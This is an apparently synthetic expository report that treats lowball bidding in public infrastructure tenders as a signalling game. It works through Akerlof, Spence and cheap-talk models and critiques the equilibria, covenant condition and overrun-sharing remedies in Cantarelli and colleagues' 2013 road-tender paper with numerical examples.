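# Lowball bidding in infrastructure procurement as a signalling game

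## Public tenders, hidden ability and signals

Lowball bidding means offering to do a job for less than it will probably cost. In public works, a construction firm (the contractor) makes the offer to a public body such as a roads department (the authority), which often has to hire the lowest bidder. Some very low offers come from firms that can build cheaply, and others come from firms that have misjudged the work or expect to recover the shortfall later. The authority sees only the price, and what it can infer from that price is a problem in signalling theory, the branch of game theory that studies what an informed party's actions reveal to an uninformed one.

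### From invitation to final bill

Suppose an authority plans a new road between two towns. Its engineers draw up plans and specifications before inviting bids. The US Federal Highway Administration (FHWA), which oversees federal money for state roads, wants these to be detailed enough to allow accurate bids (*Contract Administration Core Curriculum*, 2006). The engineers also estimate the cost of the job. Under FHWA's *Guidelines on Preparing Engineer's Estimate, Bid Reviews and Evaluation*, the estimate should be a fair and reasonable cost, so that the authority knows how much money it is committing and can compare the bids with it. Suppose the engineers estimate 50 million euros and the authority budgets that sum.

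The authority then advertises the contract. Firms send in sealed bids, so that none can see a rival's price, and nobody may change a bid after the deadline. The authority opens the bids in public and finds prices of 41 million, 46 million and 52 million. It must still check that the lowest bid is responsive (it answers the terms of the invitation) and that the firm behind it is responsible (it has the means to do such work). On US federal-aid roads, the contract must then go to the lowest responsive bidder that meets the responsibility criteria. Missouri's transport department (MoDOT) therefore tells local authorities, in *LPA:136.10 Advertisement for Bid and Project Award*, that if they want to test qualifications, they must do so before they open the bids. A rule under which the lowest acceptable bid wins is called a lowest-price award. The law may let the authority question an abnormally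 low tender before making the award, but suppose that here it does not.

The firm that bid 41 million signs and starts work. The ground turns out wetter than the survey indicated, the drainage has to change, and the firm claims payment for the extra work, which brings the final bill for the invented road to 49 million. Such changes are ordinary. *Bidding for Incomplete Contracts* (Bajari, Houghton and Tadelis, 2006) centres on changes made to highway paving plans after the award, which leave the buyer with a final cost different from the low bid.

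The road has a budget of 50 million, a bid of 41 million and a final cost of 49 million. It overran the bid by almost 20% but came in a million under budget, so any statistic on overruns needs a stated starting point. In *Explaining Cost Overruns of Large-Scale Transportation Infrastructure Projects using a Signalling Game*, Cantarelli, Chorus and Cunningham (2013) cite an often-quoted finding from earlier work by Bent Flyvbjerg and colleagues that 86% of 258 transport projects overran, with an average overrun of 28%. This does not by itself show that contractors are to blame, since a budget can be too low before any contractor has named a price.

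### Hidden ability

When the authority opened the bids, it could not see whether the winner could build the road for 41 million. In this report, a contractor is capable if it can build for the low estimate it names, and incapable if it cannot. An incapable contractor in this sense may be an excellent builder whose costs are 47 million, and a check on its machinery and past jobs could easily miss the higher cost.

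Suppose the firm that bid 46 million would have finished the same road, wet ground included, for 46 million. Then the authority chose the more expensive road by accepting the lowest bid. Economists call this adverse selection: the buyer's award rule favours worse bidders because the buyer cannot observe how bidders differ. Adverse selection happens before the contract is signed, while moral hazard arises afterwards, when the contractor does things the authority cannot easily observe, such as laying thinner asphalt or padding its claims. Cantarelli and colleagues distinguish the two by who knows what, and when. They also argue that adverse selection can lead to moral hazard, which is plausible because a firm that has promised too low a price has more reason to cut corners.

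The classic model of adverse selection, in Akerlof's *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970), is about used cars. Owners know the quality of their cars and buyers do not, so good cars and lemons (bad cars) have to sell at the same price. In Akerlof's numerical example, quality is spread evenly from 0 to 2. An owner values a car at exactly its quality, and a buyer values it at one and a half times its quality, so every car should be sold. But at a price p, only owners who value their cars at p or less will sell. The average car on offer then has quality p/2, which a buyer values at three quarters of p, so nobody buys. Lowering the price does not help, because the owners of the better remaining cars then withdraw them too, and no car sells at any price.

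The phrase "adverse selection" comes from insurance. Akerlof quotes textbooks on why Americans over 65 struggled to buy medical cover. As premiums rise, the people who still want the policy are increasingly those who expect to need it.

In the car market, the seller of a good car leaves when the price is too low, but in a tender the contractors name the prices, and the careful firm stays in and loses. The authority uses price to sort the firms even though price is the one item on the form that an incapable firm can copy exactly.

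### Messages and beliefs

A signalling game is the standard way to model this. Wolitzky (2024) gives the order of moves in *Lecture 3* of a graduate course at MIT. Chance, which theorists call Nature, draws the sender's type, with probabilities that both players know. The sender learns its type and chooses a message. The receiver sees the message but not the type, revises its belief about the type, and acts. Each player's payoff may depend on the type, the message and the action.

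In a tender, the sender is the contractor, its type is capable or incapable, and its message is a low or high estimate. The receiver is the authority, which accepts or rejects. The 2013 road-tender game has this basic structure. γ usually denotes the probability that the contractor is capable before the authority sees an estimate, and s denotes the authority's belief after seeing a low one.

Bayes' rule takes the authority from γ to s. Let *a* be the share of capable firms that bid low and *b* the share of incapable firms that do. Then

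s = γa / (γa + (1 − γ)b).

Counting firms makes this easier to see. Of 100 firms, 60 are capable, so γ is 0.60. All 60 bid low, and so do half of the 40 incapable ones. That makes 80 low bids, 60 of them from capable firms, and 60/80 is 0.75. A low bid has raised the authority's belief from 0.60 to 0.75. (A high bid, in this example, gives the firm away completely, because only incapable firms send one.)

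If all 100 firms bid low, 60 of the low bids come from capable firms. The authority therefore learns nothing about a firm's ability from its low bid, and its belief that the firm is capable stays at 0.60.

A low bid can also reduce the belief that a firm is capable. If all the incapable firms bid low but only half of the capable ones do, 30 of the 70 low bids come from capable firms, and the belief falls to about 0.43. The bid amount could be identical in all three cases. Given γ, whether a low bid is good news depends on the ratio of *a* to *b*, that is, how much more likely capable firms are to bid low than incapable ones.

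### Costly signals and cheap talk

The best-known answer, from *Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973), is about schooling. In the model, an employer cannot tell productive workers from unproductive ones when it hires them. An unproductive worker is worth 1 to the employer and a productive worker is worth 2. Schooling adds nothing to what anyone produces, but *y* units of it cost a productive worker *y*/2 in money and effort and an unproductive worker *y*.

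Suppose the employer believes that anyone with at least y* units of schooling is productive, and pays them 2 and everyone else 1. Workers will then choose either no schooling or exactly y*, since any other amount adds cost without raising the wage. An unproductive worker is left with 2 − y* after schooling and 1 without it, so stays out of school if y* is above 1. A productive worker is left with 2 − y*/2 after schooling, so goes if y* is below 2. If y* is 1.5, for example, schooling would leave an unproductive worker with 0.5 and a productive worker with 1.25, so only the productive worker goes. These choices confirm the employer's belief, so it keeps offering the same wages.

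Schooling can sort workers only if it costs the two kinds different amounts. If it costs everyone *y*, both kinds make the same choice, and whether all of them go to school or none do, the employer cannot tell them apart by it. Spence adds that a difference in cost is necessary but not sufficient. If schooling came only in lumps of one unit or three, three would be too much even for the productive workers, and one would be too little to deter the others. Sorting can also leave both kinds worse off. When half the workers are productive and nobody goes to school, everyone earns the average, 1.5, which is more than the 1 and 1.25 that the two kinds end up with in the schooling example.

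In tenders, the condition is that a low estimate must cost an incapable contractor more than a capable one, perhaps because the incapable one has to pay for its own overrun. The rival accounts of low bids disagree largely about whether real contracts meet this condition. Spence also assumed that job seekers enter the market too rarely to build a reputation for honest signals, whereas a road builder may soon bid again.

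Screening reverses the order of moves. The uninformed side goes first and offers a menu, and the informed side reveals its type by what it picks. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Markets with Asymmetric Information* (2001) gives the example of insurers offering a cheaper policy with a deductible just large enough to put off high-risk customers.

Cheap talk is at the other extreme from schooling, because sending the message does not itself affect the sender's payoff. Farrell and Rabin (1996), in *Cheap Talk*, show that such messages can still be informative, depending on what the sender wants. In their example, a company must put a new employee, Sally, into a demanding or an undemanding job, and only she knows whether she has high ability. If a low-ability Sally would be miserable in the demanding job, she tells the truth and the company can believe her. They then suppose that the demanding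 job pays better and the company cannot easily monitor performance, so Sally wants that job whatever her ability. She would now claim high ability in either case, so the company learns nothing from her claim. It falls back on its prior belief and, with their numbers, gives her the undemanding job even if she has high ability, because she cannot convincingly say so.

*Strategic Information Transmission* (Sobel and Crawford, 1982) shows that when the sender wants to exaggerate only somewhat, talk can still convey rough information, such as which broad range the truth lies in. But if the sender always prefers the same one of two actions, as a contractor does when it wants the job whatever its own type, no equilibrium of a cheap-talk game is informative (Wolitzky, 2024, *Lecture 4* of the same course).

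In tenders, a message is best treated as cheap talk if it costs the sender the same whether it is true or false. A bid is not free, since it fixes a price, but Spence's equal-cost case shows that even an expensive message can reveal nothing.

### Equilibrium, and beliefs that nobody tests

The examples so far have all used the idea of an equilibrium, and the version that suits signalling games is the perfect Bayesian equilibrium. In this equilibrium, each type of sender chooses the message that is best for it, given how the receiver will respond. After every message, the receiver chooses the action that is best for it, given what it then believes. The receiver forms these beliefs using Bayes' rule wherever the rule applies.

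In a pooling equilibrium all types send the same message, so the receiver's belief stays at the prior, as the authority's does when it faces 100 low bids. In a separating equilibrium each type sends a different message and the receiver learns the type for certain, as Spence's employer does when y* is 1.5. Mixed patterns, such as the one in which half of the incapable firms bid low, are semi-separating if they are equilibria.

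The definition says "wherever the rule applies" because Bayes' rule divides by the number of senders who chose a message. If nobody chose it, the rule would divide by zero, so the receiver may believe anything about a sender who unexpectedly does. These beliefs can still affect what senders do. An authority convinced that only incapable firms bid high will reject every high bid. If it accepts low ones, no firm bids high, and the authority never sees a case that might correct its belief. Spence noticed the same thing in the job market, where an employer's beliefs about levels of schooling that nobody acquires survive because no data contradict them.

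This is why signalling games tend to have many equilibria, some of them implausible. In *Signaling Games and Stable Equilibria*, Cho and Kreps (1987) proposed ruling out the implausible ones by restricting what a receiver may believe after an unexpected message. Under their best-known restriction, the intuitive criterion, the receiver should not attribute such a message to a type that could not possibly gain by sending it.

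In Spence's example, half the workers are productive, and everyone earns 1.5 when nobody goes to school. If one worker then gets 0.75 units of schooling, the employer can work out which type would have done so. Even at the top wage of 2, an unproductive worker would be left with 1.25, less than the 1.5 available without schooling, while a productive worker would be left with 1.625. Only a productive worker could have had a reason to get the schooling, so the employer should pay this worker 2. The other productive workers then enrol too, and the pooling equilibrium no longer holds.

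The argument works only if the two types differ in what they stand to gain. If capable and incapable contractors profit equally from winning and lose equally from rejection, an unexpected high bid makes equal sense for both, and the criterion gives the authority no reason to revise even a foolish belief about who made it.

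## The view that a low estimate reveals nothing

Cantarelli and colleagues wanted to explain why large public works so often cost more than promised, and they doubted that poor data or honest optimism could be the main reason. Capable and incapable contractors have exactly the same payoffs in their road-tender game. In their account, a contractor bids low because low bids win contracts, and the authority cannot tell from the bid whether the contractor can build for that price.

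Most of this follows from the paper's choice of payoffs. There is one exception, a case in which truthful estimates survive. Some of the paper's further claims, about when an agreement with the industry would help and how large an overrun can get, do not follow from the payoffs.

### Who gets what

One contractor, capable with probability γ, names either the low estimate L or the high estimate H, and one authority accepts or rejects it.

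A contractor that gets the job gains R, the reputation a firm earns from each project it carries out. A contractor that does not get the job gains 0. The paper assumes that the contractor's costs equal its estimate, so it makes no profit on the building work and the price does not affect its payoff. This assumption matters a great deal later.

The authority values the road at I. If it hires a capable contractor at the low estimate, it is left with I − L. If the low bidder turns out to be incapable, the authority also pays the overrun C and is left with I − L − C. A high estimate leaves it with I − H whoever sent it, since the model has no overruns at the high price. Rejection leaves it with 0. (The paper describes I as already net of the minimum building cost, but its payoffs then subtract the price, so I only makes sense as the road's full value.)

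The paper uses symbols instead of numbers. As an example, let L be 80, H 110, C 50 and R 10, all in millions of euros, and let γ be 0.6. The results for these values are calculated from the model's payoffs and do not appear in the paper. If the road is worth 120, the authority's payoff is 40 with a capable low bidder, −10 with an incapable low bidder and 10 with any high bidder.

An incapable firm therefore costs the authority 130 if it bids low and 110 if it bids high, so a false estimate costs the authority an extra 20. If the overrun C were 20, the incapable low bidder would cost 100, and the authority would be better off with the false estimate than with the true one.

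Each side has four strategies. The contractor's strategy specifies which estimate it would submit as each type, and the authority's specifies how it would respond to each estimate. Each cell gives the contractor's expected payoff first and the authority's second.

| Estimates | Accept both | Accept only low | Accept only high | Reject both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both types low | R; I − L − (1 − γ)C | R; I − L − (1 − γ)C | 0; 0 | 0; 0 |
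| Truthful: capable low, incapable high | R; γ(I − L) + (1 − γ)(I − H) | γR; γ(I − L) | (1 − γ)R; (1 − γ)(I − H) | 0; 0 |
| Reversed: capable high, incapable low | R; γ(I − H) + (1 − γ)(I − L − C) | (1 − γ)R; (1 − γ)(I − L − C) | γR; γ(I − H) | 0; 0 |
| Both types high | R; I − H | 0; 0 | R; I − H | 0; 0 |

### Why the estimate is cheap talk

Suppose the authority accepts a low estimate with probability p and a high one with probability q. Capable and incapable contractors alike expect pR from bidding low and qR from bidding high. If p is larger than q, both types bid low, and if q is larger, both bid high. They can behave differently only when p equals q, in which case the estimate doesn't affect the chance of getting the job.

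This completes the proof, which holds whether the authority follows a fixed rule or sometimes accepts and sometimes rejects the same estimate. The contractor is in the same position as Sally when she wants the better-paid job whatever her ability. Farrell and Rabin call a type "self-signaling" if the sender wants to be taken for that type if and only if it is that type. Neither type of contractor qualifies, because an incapable firm gains nothing from being known as incapable.

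The estimate is not quite cheap talk by the strict definition in Wolitzky's lecture, though, because a cheap-talk message does not directly affect anyone's payoff, and this one fixes what the authority pays. So the general result for a sender who always wants the same one of two actions does not settle the matter here. Both types can win with different estimates, and the authority can still care a good deal about which estimates they send.

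If the authority's belief after a low estimate is s, accepting brings in s(I − L) + (1 − s)(I − L − C) on average. This simplifies to a rule: accept if

I − L − C(1 − s) ≥ 0.

The authority accepts a low estimate when s is at least 1 − (I − L)/C. This threshold is 0.2 for a road worth 120 and 0.5 for a road worth 105. If the road is worth more than 130, the authority accepts a low estimate even from a firm it knows to be incapable. It accepts a high estimate if I is at least H, whatever it believes about the firm.

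### Eight equilibria, or ten

The paper uses Nash equilibrium, which requires only that each side's strategy be a best reply to the other's. When the authority accepts both estimates or rejects both, all four of the contractor's strategies do equally well. When it accepts only one estimate, the contractor does best by sending that one, whichever type it is. That leaves ten cells of the table where the contractor has no reason to change strategy.

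Cantarelli's doctoral thesis, *Cost Overruns in Large-Scale Transport Infrastructure Projects* (2011), which includes the paper as a chapter, marks the same ten cells but gives them eight numbers. In two cases, a pair of cells shares a number because both lead to the same outcome. All ten are only candidate equilibria, because the authority's strategy must also be a best reply, which depends on the values. The conditions below come from comparing the authority's payoffs along each row. The last two columns give the authority's payoff wherever the equilibrium exists.

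| No. | Estimates | Authority | Condition | I = 120 | I = 105 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Both low | Accepts both, or only low | I − L − (1 − γ)C ≥ 0 | 20 | 5 |
| 2 | Both low | Rejects both | I − L − (1 − γ)C ≤ 0 | – | – |
| 3 | Reversed | Accepts both | I ≥ H and I ≥ L + C | – | – |
| 4 | Reversed | Rejects both | I ≤ H and I ≤ L + C | – | 0 |
| 5 | Truthful | Accepts both | I ≥ H | 28 | – |
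| 6 | Truthful | Rejects both | I ≤ L | – | – |
| 7 | Both high | Accepts both, or only high | I ≥ H | 10 | – |
| 8 | Both high | Rejects both | I ≤ H | – | 0 |

Overruns happen in equilibria 1 and 3. The paper's argument depends on equilibrium 1, the pooling case, in which every firm bids low. The authority therefore keeps its belief at γ and hires because the average firm is good enough.

In equilibrium 3, only incapable firms bid low. The authority knows this and hires them anyway because the road is worth more than the full 130. The paper describes this equilibrium as a "bluffing" contractor facing a government that accepts any bid, but the low bid does not deceive the authority.

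The authority is also not fooled on average in equilibrium 1. At I = 120, it expects an overrun of 50 with probability 0.4, counts that as a cost of 20, and still expects a net gain. Its records would look dreadful anyway, because 40% of such roads would overrun their bids, each by 62.5%, and none would come in below the bid.

Equilibrium 5 is the exception to the paper's pessimism about truthful bidding. At I = 120 the authority gains from accepting either estimate, so a contractor loses nothing by telling the truth. The paper argues that a price can never be informative here because all types may play all strategies when the authority accepts everything. That shows only that contractors need not bid truthfully, and the paper's own table includes truthful bidding as an equilibrium.

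In equilibrium 5 the authority hires both types, so what it learns does not help it choose a firm. It gains only because the incapable firm names 110 at the start instead of running up a bill of 130.

This alternative is not available at I = 105, because accepting a high bid would lose the authority 5, so it rejects high bids from either type. If it accepts low bids, both types send them, its belief stays at 0.6, and accepting earns it 5. This is the only equilibrium in which the authority builds anything. If it could see the firm's type, it would hire only capable firms and earn 15.

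Equilibria 4 and 8 also exist at that value, and nothing gets built in either. In equilibrium 8, everyone bids high and the authority rejects everyone. It would reject a low bid too, because it believes, without having seen one, that low bids come from incapable firms. The intuitive criterion cannot rule this out. But if the authority kept to its prior belief of 0.6 on seeing an unexpected low bid, it would accept, so equilibrium 8 is an implausible forecast. With a weaker field of contractors, however, the failure is real and close to the collapse of Akerlof's car market. If γ were 0.4, pooling on low would be worth −5 and the authority would build nothing, even though four firms in ten could deliver a road worth 105 for 80.

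### A law against high bids

Equilibrium 1 has two versions, and when the road is worth 120 (I = 120), one of them rests on a threat. The authority says it will accept only low estimates, so everyone bids low and it never has to carry out the threat. This is a Nash equilibrium. But if a high bid did arrive, the authority would be 10 better off accepting it, whoever sent it, so it could not credibly threaten to refuse unless it were bound to. Perfect Bayesian equilibrium excludes this version because it requires the authority to choose its best response even to a bid that nobody makes.

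A law can make the authority's refusal of a high estimate credible. In a game with one contractor and two prices, the closest equivalent to a lowest-price award rule is an obligation to reject the high estimate. Only a low estimate can then win, so both types submit one, and the authority gets 20 instead of the 28 it would get under truthful bidding. The difference of 8 is the damage from a false estimate (20) multiplied by the probability that the firm is incapable (0.4).

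This gives an exact meaning to the complaint that lowest-price award rewards misrepresentation. An incapable firm still gets R = 10 from winning with a false estimate, but the payoff from the true estimate has fallen from 10 to 0.

The loss of 8 from the law assumes that firms would otherwise be truthful, but the payoffs give them no reason to be. When the authority accepts both estimates, firms can mix them in many ways. As long as low bids stay acceptable, the authority's average payoff at I = 120 is 10 + 18*a* − 8*b*, where *a* and *b* are again the shares of capable and incapable firms that bid low. This payoff is highest, at 28, when firms are truthful, and lowest, at 5, when every incapable firm and only one in six capable firms bids low. In that worst case, low bids are worth nothing on average, and all the gain comes from the other half of the firms, which bid high. With the law,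 the average payoff is always 20.

At I = 105 the law changes nothing, because the authority would reject high bids anyway.

The model also leaves out rivals, although the paper describes an open tender. Suppose two contractors bid for the road worth 120, each capable with probability 0.6 independently of the other, and the law leaves the authority free to choose. If both bid truthfully, the authority prefers a low bid worth 40 to a high one worth 10. An honest incapable firm then wins only half the time when its rival is also incapable, and never otherwise, so its chance is 20%. If it bid low instead, it would beat an incapable rival and tie with a capable one, for a 70% chance. Truthful bidding therefore breaks down even when no law restricts the authority's choice.

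Universal low bidding still holds when there is a second bidder. Each low bid is worth 20 on average, a stray high bid is worth 10, and a firm that switched to the high price would lose. Competition sustains low bidding here, as the law did in the one-contractor game. To protect honest high bids in a contest, the authority would have to commit to ignoring the price difference, for example by drawing lots among all acceptable bids. It would then have to explain to taxpayers why it had turned down the cheaper offer.

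### Truth that rests on indifference

Even with one contractor and no law, truthful bidding is an odd equilibrium. The contractor gets 10 whether it lies or tells the truth, and it happens to pick the estimate that fits its type.

Theorists say that a sender in this situation has transparent motives, meaning that everybody knows what it wants and that this does not depend on what it knows. Lipnowski and Ravid (2020), in *Cheap Talk with Transparent Motives*, found that such a sender can gain credibility by degrading self-serving information. In an example that Wolitzky works through, the sender has two messages. One reveals the truth, and the receiver responds with an option that lies between the sender's best and worst outcomes. The other is blurred just enough to leave the receiver undecided between the best and the worst, and the receiver picks each half the time. Both messages give the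 sender the same average payoff. A contractor can only win or lose the job, so it has no middle outcome that could match the average payoff of such a gamble.

All such equilibria are fragile because they require the sender to do equally well from every message it sends. Barton (2024), in *Robust Communication Between Parties with Nearly Independent Preferences*, adds small private variations to the sender's preferences and finds that persuasion then becomes impossible in almost every case.

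Suppose that in a tender, half of all firms slightly prefer the bigger contract and half the smaller one, for reasons unrelated to their capability. Nothing else separates the two estimates, so this preference decides every bid. Half of each type bids low, so the authority's belief after a low bid is 0.6 again, and its payoff at I = 120 is 15. Wolitzky raises the same doubt in his lecture and suggests it to his students as a topic for a paper.

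But some small changes preserve informative communication. *Robust equilibria in cheap-talk games with fairly transparent motives* (Steg, Garashli and colleagues, 2023) lets the sender's preferences depend slightly on the truth, in a way that the receiver knows. If an equilibrium has to survive every such change, only the payoffs available without communication remain. Yet some informative equilibria, including the one that is best for the sender, survive whole ranges of small changes. The theorems concern messages that do not directly affect payoffs, so they do not apply directly to estimates. In the tender, though, a small change can also either destroy truthful bidding or make it robust, depending on the direction of the change.

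A cost of lying can help make estimates honest. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* adds such a cost to the model of Crawford and Sobel, where k measures its intensity and k = 0 gives ordinary cheap talk. In the road tender, suppose an incapable firm that wins with a low estimate loses k, out of conscience or embarrassment. If I = 120 and the authority accepts both estimates, the firm gets 10 from telling the truth and 10 − k from lying, so any k above zero makes it honest. If the authority rejects high bids, because the road is worth only 105 or because the law requires it, the firm gets 0 from telling the truth, and k has to exceed 10 to make it honest.

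Farrell and Rabin remark that people do not seem to lie as much as game theory suggests they should. That makes truthful bidding at 120 more plausible, at least with one bidder. It makes truthful bidding little more plausible when the road is worth 105, because the firm would have to give up 10 million euros to be honest.

### A promise to accept high bids

Cantarelli and colleagues consider a remedy that leaves the payoffs alone. The authority promises to accept high bids, and in return incapable firms give a full account of their costs. They call this a covenant, and they report that the Dutch infrastructure ministry, which funded their research, had adopted a memorandum of understanding on high bids. Their condition for a credible covenant is

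γ > (H − I)/(H − L).

They say that it comes from comparing "accept both" with "accept only low" when firms are truthful. It does not. The two strategies differ only in what happens to high bids, so that comparison gives I > H, and γ disappears. The published condition comes from comparing "accept both" with "reject both":

γ(I − L) + (1 − γ)(I − H) > 0,

which rearranges to the inequality in the paper.

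The slip matters because the authority needs a binding promise at I = 105 but not at I = 120. At I = 120 it accepts high bids out of self-interest. At I = 105 it loses 5 on every high bid it accepts, so it would like to reject each one despite having promised to accept it. If the promise binds and firms are truthful, the authority makes 13 on average, compared with 5 when everyone bids low, because it takes small losses on high bids but avoids large ones on false low bids.

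Whether the covenant is worthwhile depends on what the authority would do without it. If the authority would accept pooled low bids, the gain from the covenant is (1 − γ)(L + C − H), which is positive whenever an overrun costs more than the gap between the two estimates. The share of capable firms affects the size of this gain but not its sign. If the authority would build nothing, the published condition is correct.

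Either way, the paper overstates how competent contractors have to be when it concludes that covenants suit only highly competent markets. At I = 105, the published condition only requires γ to exceed one sixth. If only one firm in five were capable, pooled low bids would be unacceptable, but the covenant would still bring in 1.

I am more worried about whether the contractors will keep their side of the bargain. Once the authority has promised to accept every bid, firms are again indifferent between bidding high and low. The authority loses 5 on every road if they all bid high, and 13 on average if the capable firms bid high and the incapable ones bid low.

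### How large an overrun can get

The paper says that in its model an overrun cannot exceed the full value of the infrastructure, and calls this a "clear and falsifiable hypothesis". It adds that at least one notable case has falsified it, citing a newspaper report on the Big Dig, Boston's highway tunnel project.

The game sets no such limit. When everyone bids low, the authority goes on accepting as long as

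C ≤ (I − L)/(1 − γ).

At I = 120 and γ = 0.6, the largest tolerable overrun is 100, which is less than the road's value. At γ = 0.9 it is 400, more than three times the value. The limit exceeds I whenever γ is greater than L/I, which is two thirds here. When incapable firms are rare, the gains from the many roads that cost 80 can cover an occasional very large overrun, and an authority that knows this will keep accepting low bids. An overrun larger than the project's value is therefore no evidence against the model, but it would be evidence against the model if an authority kept hiring when the *average* overrun exceeded I − L.

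The paper also predicts that overruns will be worse where contractors are less competent, and proposes testing this by comparing local markets. With pooled low bids the average overrun is (1 − γ)C, which rises as γ falls until the authority stops hiring. At I = 105, the average overrun reaches 25 when half the firms are capable. Below that share no roads are built, so the markets with the least competent contractors would record no overruns. The paper recognises part of this problem when it warns that ordinary data leave out projects that never reached a contract. In this model, those projects are concentrated in the markets where the paper predicts the biggest overruns.

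### If a capable firm keeps the difference

All these results depend on the assumption that a contractor's costs equal its estimate. This is strange for a capable firm, because even if it can build the road for 80, in the model it spends 110 when it wins with a bid of 110.

Suppose instead that a capable firm spends 80 and keeps the other 30, while everything else stays the same. It now gets 10 from winning with the low estimate and 40 from winning with the high one. An incapable firm still gets 10 either way, since it needs the full 110 to build and the authority pays for any overrun. The two types no longer have the same preferences, so the proof that the estimate is cheap talk no longer applies. But this difference works against the authority, because capable firms send high bids wherever it accepts them.

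At I = 120 the authority always accepts a high bid, so every capable firm bids high. A low bid could then come only from an incapable firm, and accepting it would be worth −10 to the authority. The authority therefore rejects low bids, so incapable firms bid high too and bidding is no longer truthful. The authority makes 10 on every road.

At I = 140 the authority is willing to pay the full 130, so it accepts low bids even from firms it knows to be incapable. Those firms are indifferent between the estimates, and in one equilibrium they all bid low while the capable firms all bid high. A low estimate then shows with certainty that the firm is incapable. The base game also has this equilibrium at I = 140 (equilibrium 3), but there truthful bidding is an equilibrium too. Once capable firms keep the margin, at any value of I where the authority accepts high estimates, a low estimate never raises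 the probability that the firm is capable.

The margin also makes the covenant unworkable. At I = 105, if the authority promised to accept both estimates, every capable firm would bid high, and the authority would lose money on every bid.

Cantarelli and colleagues list the restriction to two estimates and two types among their limitations, and they say that a continuous range of estimates would lead to the same outcome. That is reasonable with their payoffs, because a firm that gains R at any accepted price has no reason to prefer one accepted price to another. But a single firm that keeps the margin wants the highest price the authority will accept. If it could name any figure for a road worth 120, it would ask for just under 120 and leave the authority with almost nothing.

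This strengthens the case for lowest-price award. When I = 120 and capable firms keep the margin, a law against high bids raises the authority's payoff from 10 to 20, whereas in the original game the same law could lower it from 28 to 20. The law now stops capable firms from charging 110 for work that costs them 80, but the authority has to bear incapable firms' overruns. The authority gains overall whenever H − L is greater than (1 − γ)C. Here it saves 30 on the price and takes on an expected overrun of 20.

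## The view that penalties and track records make low estimates informative

In the basic game the authority pays for every overrun, so under the law against high bids it bears an expected overrun of 20. Cantarelli and colleagues also consider making the contractor pay part of the overrun, for example under a public–private partnership. A false low estimate then costs an incapable firm money, while a true one costs a capable firm nothing. In Spence's model, schooling can sort workers because of the same kind of difference in cost.

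### Sharing the overrun

Let f be the share of the overrun that the contractor pays. An incapable firm hired at the low estimate now gets R − fC, and the authority gets I − L − (1 − f)C. The other payoffs do not change.

If the road is worth 105, the authority rejects high bids. An incapable firm can bid low and get R − fC, or bid high and get nothing. It stays honest if

fC ≥ R.

With an overrun of 50 and a gain of 10 from being hired, f has to be at least 0.2. At exactly 0.2 the firm is indifferent, so a cautious authority would set f slightly higher. Capable firms never overrun in this model, so they bid low whatever f is. Every low bid now comes from a capable firm, and the authority's belief that a low bidder is capable rises from 0.6 to 1. The authority builds the road six times out of ten and gains 25 each time, for an average of 15, compared with 5 when everyone bids low. It could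 do no better if it saw each firm's type directly. No firm pays the penalty, because the firms that would owe it don't bid low.

A smaller share has much less effect. At f = 0.1 an incapable firm still makes 5 from a false low bid, so every firm bids low and the estimate carries no information. The authority's payoff rises from 5 to 7, but only because incapable firms refund a tenth of their overruns. Cantarelli and colleagues conclude that sharing eliminates the equilibria with overruns, but for the road worth 105 this is true only when f is at least 0.2.

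A large enough penalty can also revive a market that had collapsed. When only 40% of firms were capable, pooled low bids were worth −5 to the authority, so it built nothing. With the penalty, it hires only the capable firms and earns 10 on average. The intuitive criterion also now rules out the equilibrium in which every firm bids high and the authority rejects them all. If f is above 0.2, an incapable firm would lose money by winning with an unexpected low bid, while a capable one would gain 10. The authority should therefore attribute such a bid to a capable firm and accept it.

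At I = 120 the authority accepts high bids too, and any positive f makes incapable firms bid honestly, since they can get the full 10 by bidding high. Capable firms are still indifferent between bidding low and high. This is a problem because the authority earns 28 if they bid low but only 10 if they all bid high. A capable firm will bid high if it keeps the 30 it saves on a high bid.

A law against high bids solves this problem. Capable firms then have to bid low to win, and incapable firms no longer want to if f is at least 0.2. The authority earns 24 on average, compared with 20 under the same law without the penalty. Awarding contracts to the lowest bidder can therefore keep bids honest if contractors pay for enough of the overruns, although it rewards misrepresentation when the authority pays for them.

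At I = 120, competition lowers the required share if the authority is free to accept high bids. With two bidders and the original payoffs, an honest incapable firm wins 20% of the time and a dishonest one 70%. For an incapable firm, an honest bid is therefore worth 2 and a false low bid is worth 0.7 × (10 − 50f), so honesty is the better choice once f reaches about 0.14. At least one of the two firms is capable 84% of the time, and the authority's average payoff rises to about 35, from 20 when everyone bids low and it pays for every overrun.

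### Hidden savings and padded bids

These results assume that an incapable firm can afford its share and cannot avoid the overrun by other means. Cantarelli and colleagues themselves worry about the second assumption, because a contractor that has to pay for overruns may stay within budget by cutting scope or quality where the authority cannot monitor the work.

Suppose an incapable firm can hide the whole overrun by building a worse road, and that doing so costs it 4 million in effort and risk. Its false low bid is then worth at least 6 million whatever the value of f, so the estimate is uninformative again. At f = 0.05, the firm would rather pay 2.5 million towards a visible overrun than spend 4 million hiding it. Once f is above 0.08, hiding is cheaper. A tougher contract would then lead the firm to build a defective road instead of reporting an overrun, and the authority's cost records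 would look good because they don't show the defects.

Cantarelli and colleagues also warn that contractors who carry too much risk will submit unrealistically high bids. The two-type game cannot produce this result, because capable firms never overrun and so never pay a penalty. But suppose that bad ground causes an overrun of 50 on a quarter of capable firms' roads. A capable firm then expects 10 − 12.5f from winning with a low bid. At I = 105 it bids low only if f is at most 0.8, so the authority has to set f between 0.2 and 0.8. Above 0.8, every firm would lose money on a low bid and the authority rejects the high one, so the road doesn't get built.

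At I = 120, the authority accepts high bids, so even a small share leads capable firms to bid high, which earns them 10 without the risk. For risk-averse firms, the upper limit would also have to be lower than 0.8. The penalty works best where ability rather than luck explains most overruns.

### A noisy record

The other remedy in the 2013 paper is what Cantarelli and colleagues call a benchmark system. It leaves the contractor's payoffs alone and gives the authority a record of how firms performed on earlier jobs. The record rates a capable firm as able with probability q and an incapable firm as able with probability r. If both types bid low, the authority's belief after a good rating is

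s = γq / (γq + (1 − γ)r).

Suppose only 30% of contractors are capable (γ = 0.3) and the road is worth 105. Without track records, a low bid is worth −10 to the authority on average, so it signs no contracts. If track records are available, with q = 0.8 and r = 0.2, then out of 100 firms, 24 of the 30 capable ones get a good rating, as do 14 of the 70 incapable ones. A low bidder with a good rating is therefore capable with probability 24/38, or 0.63, which is above the 0.5 that the authority needs. The authority signs 38 contracts for every 100 tenders and earns an average of 2.5 per tender. With perfect information, it would earn 7.5.

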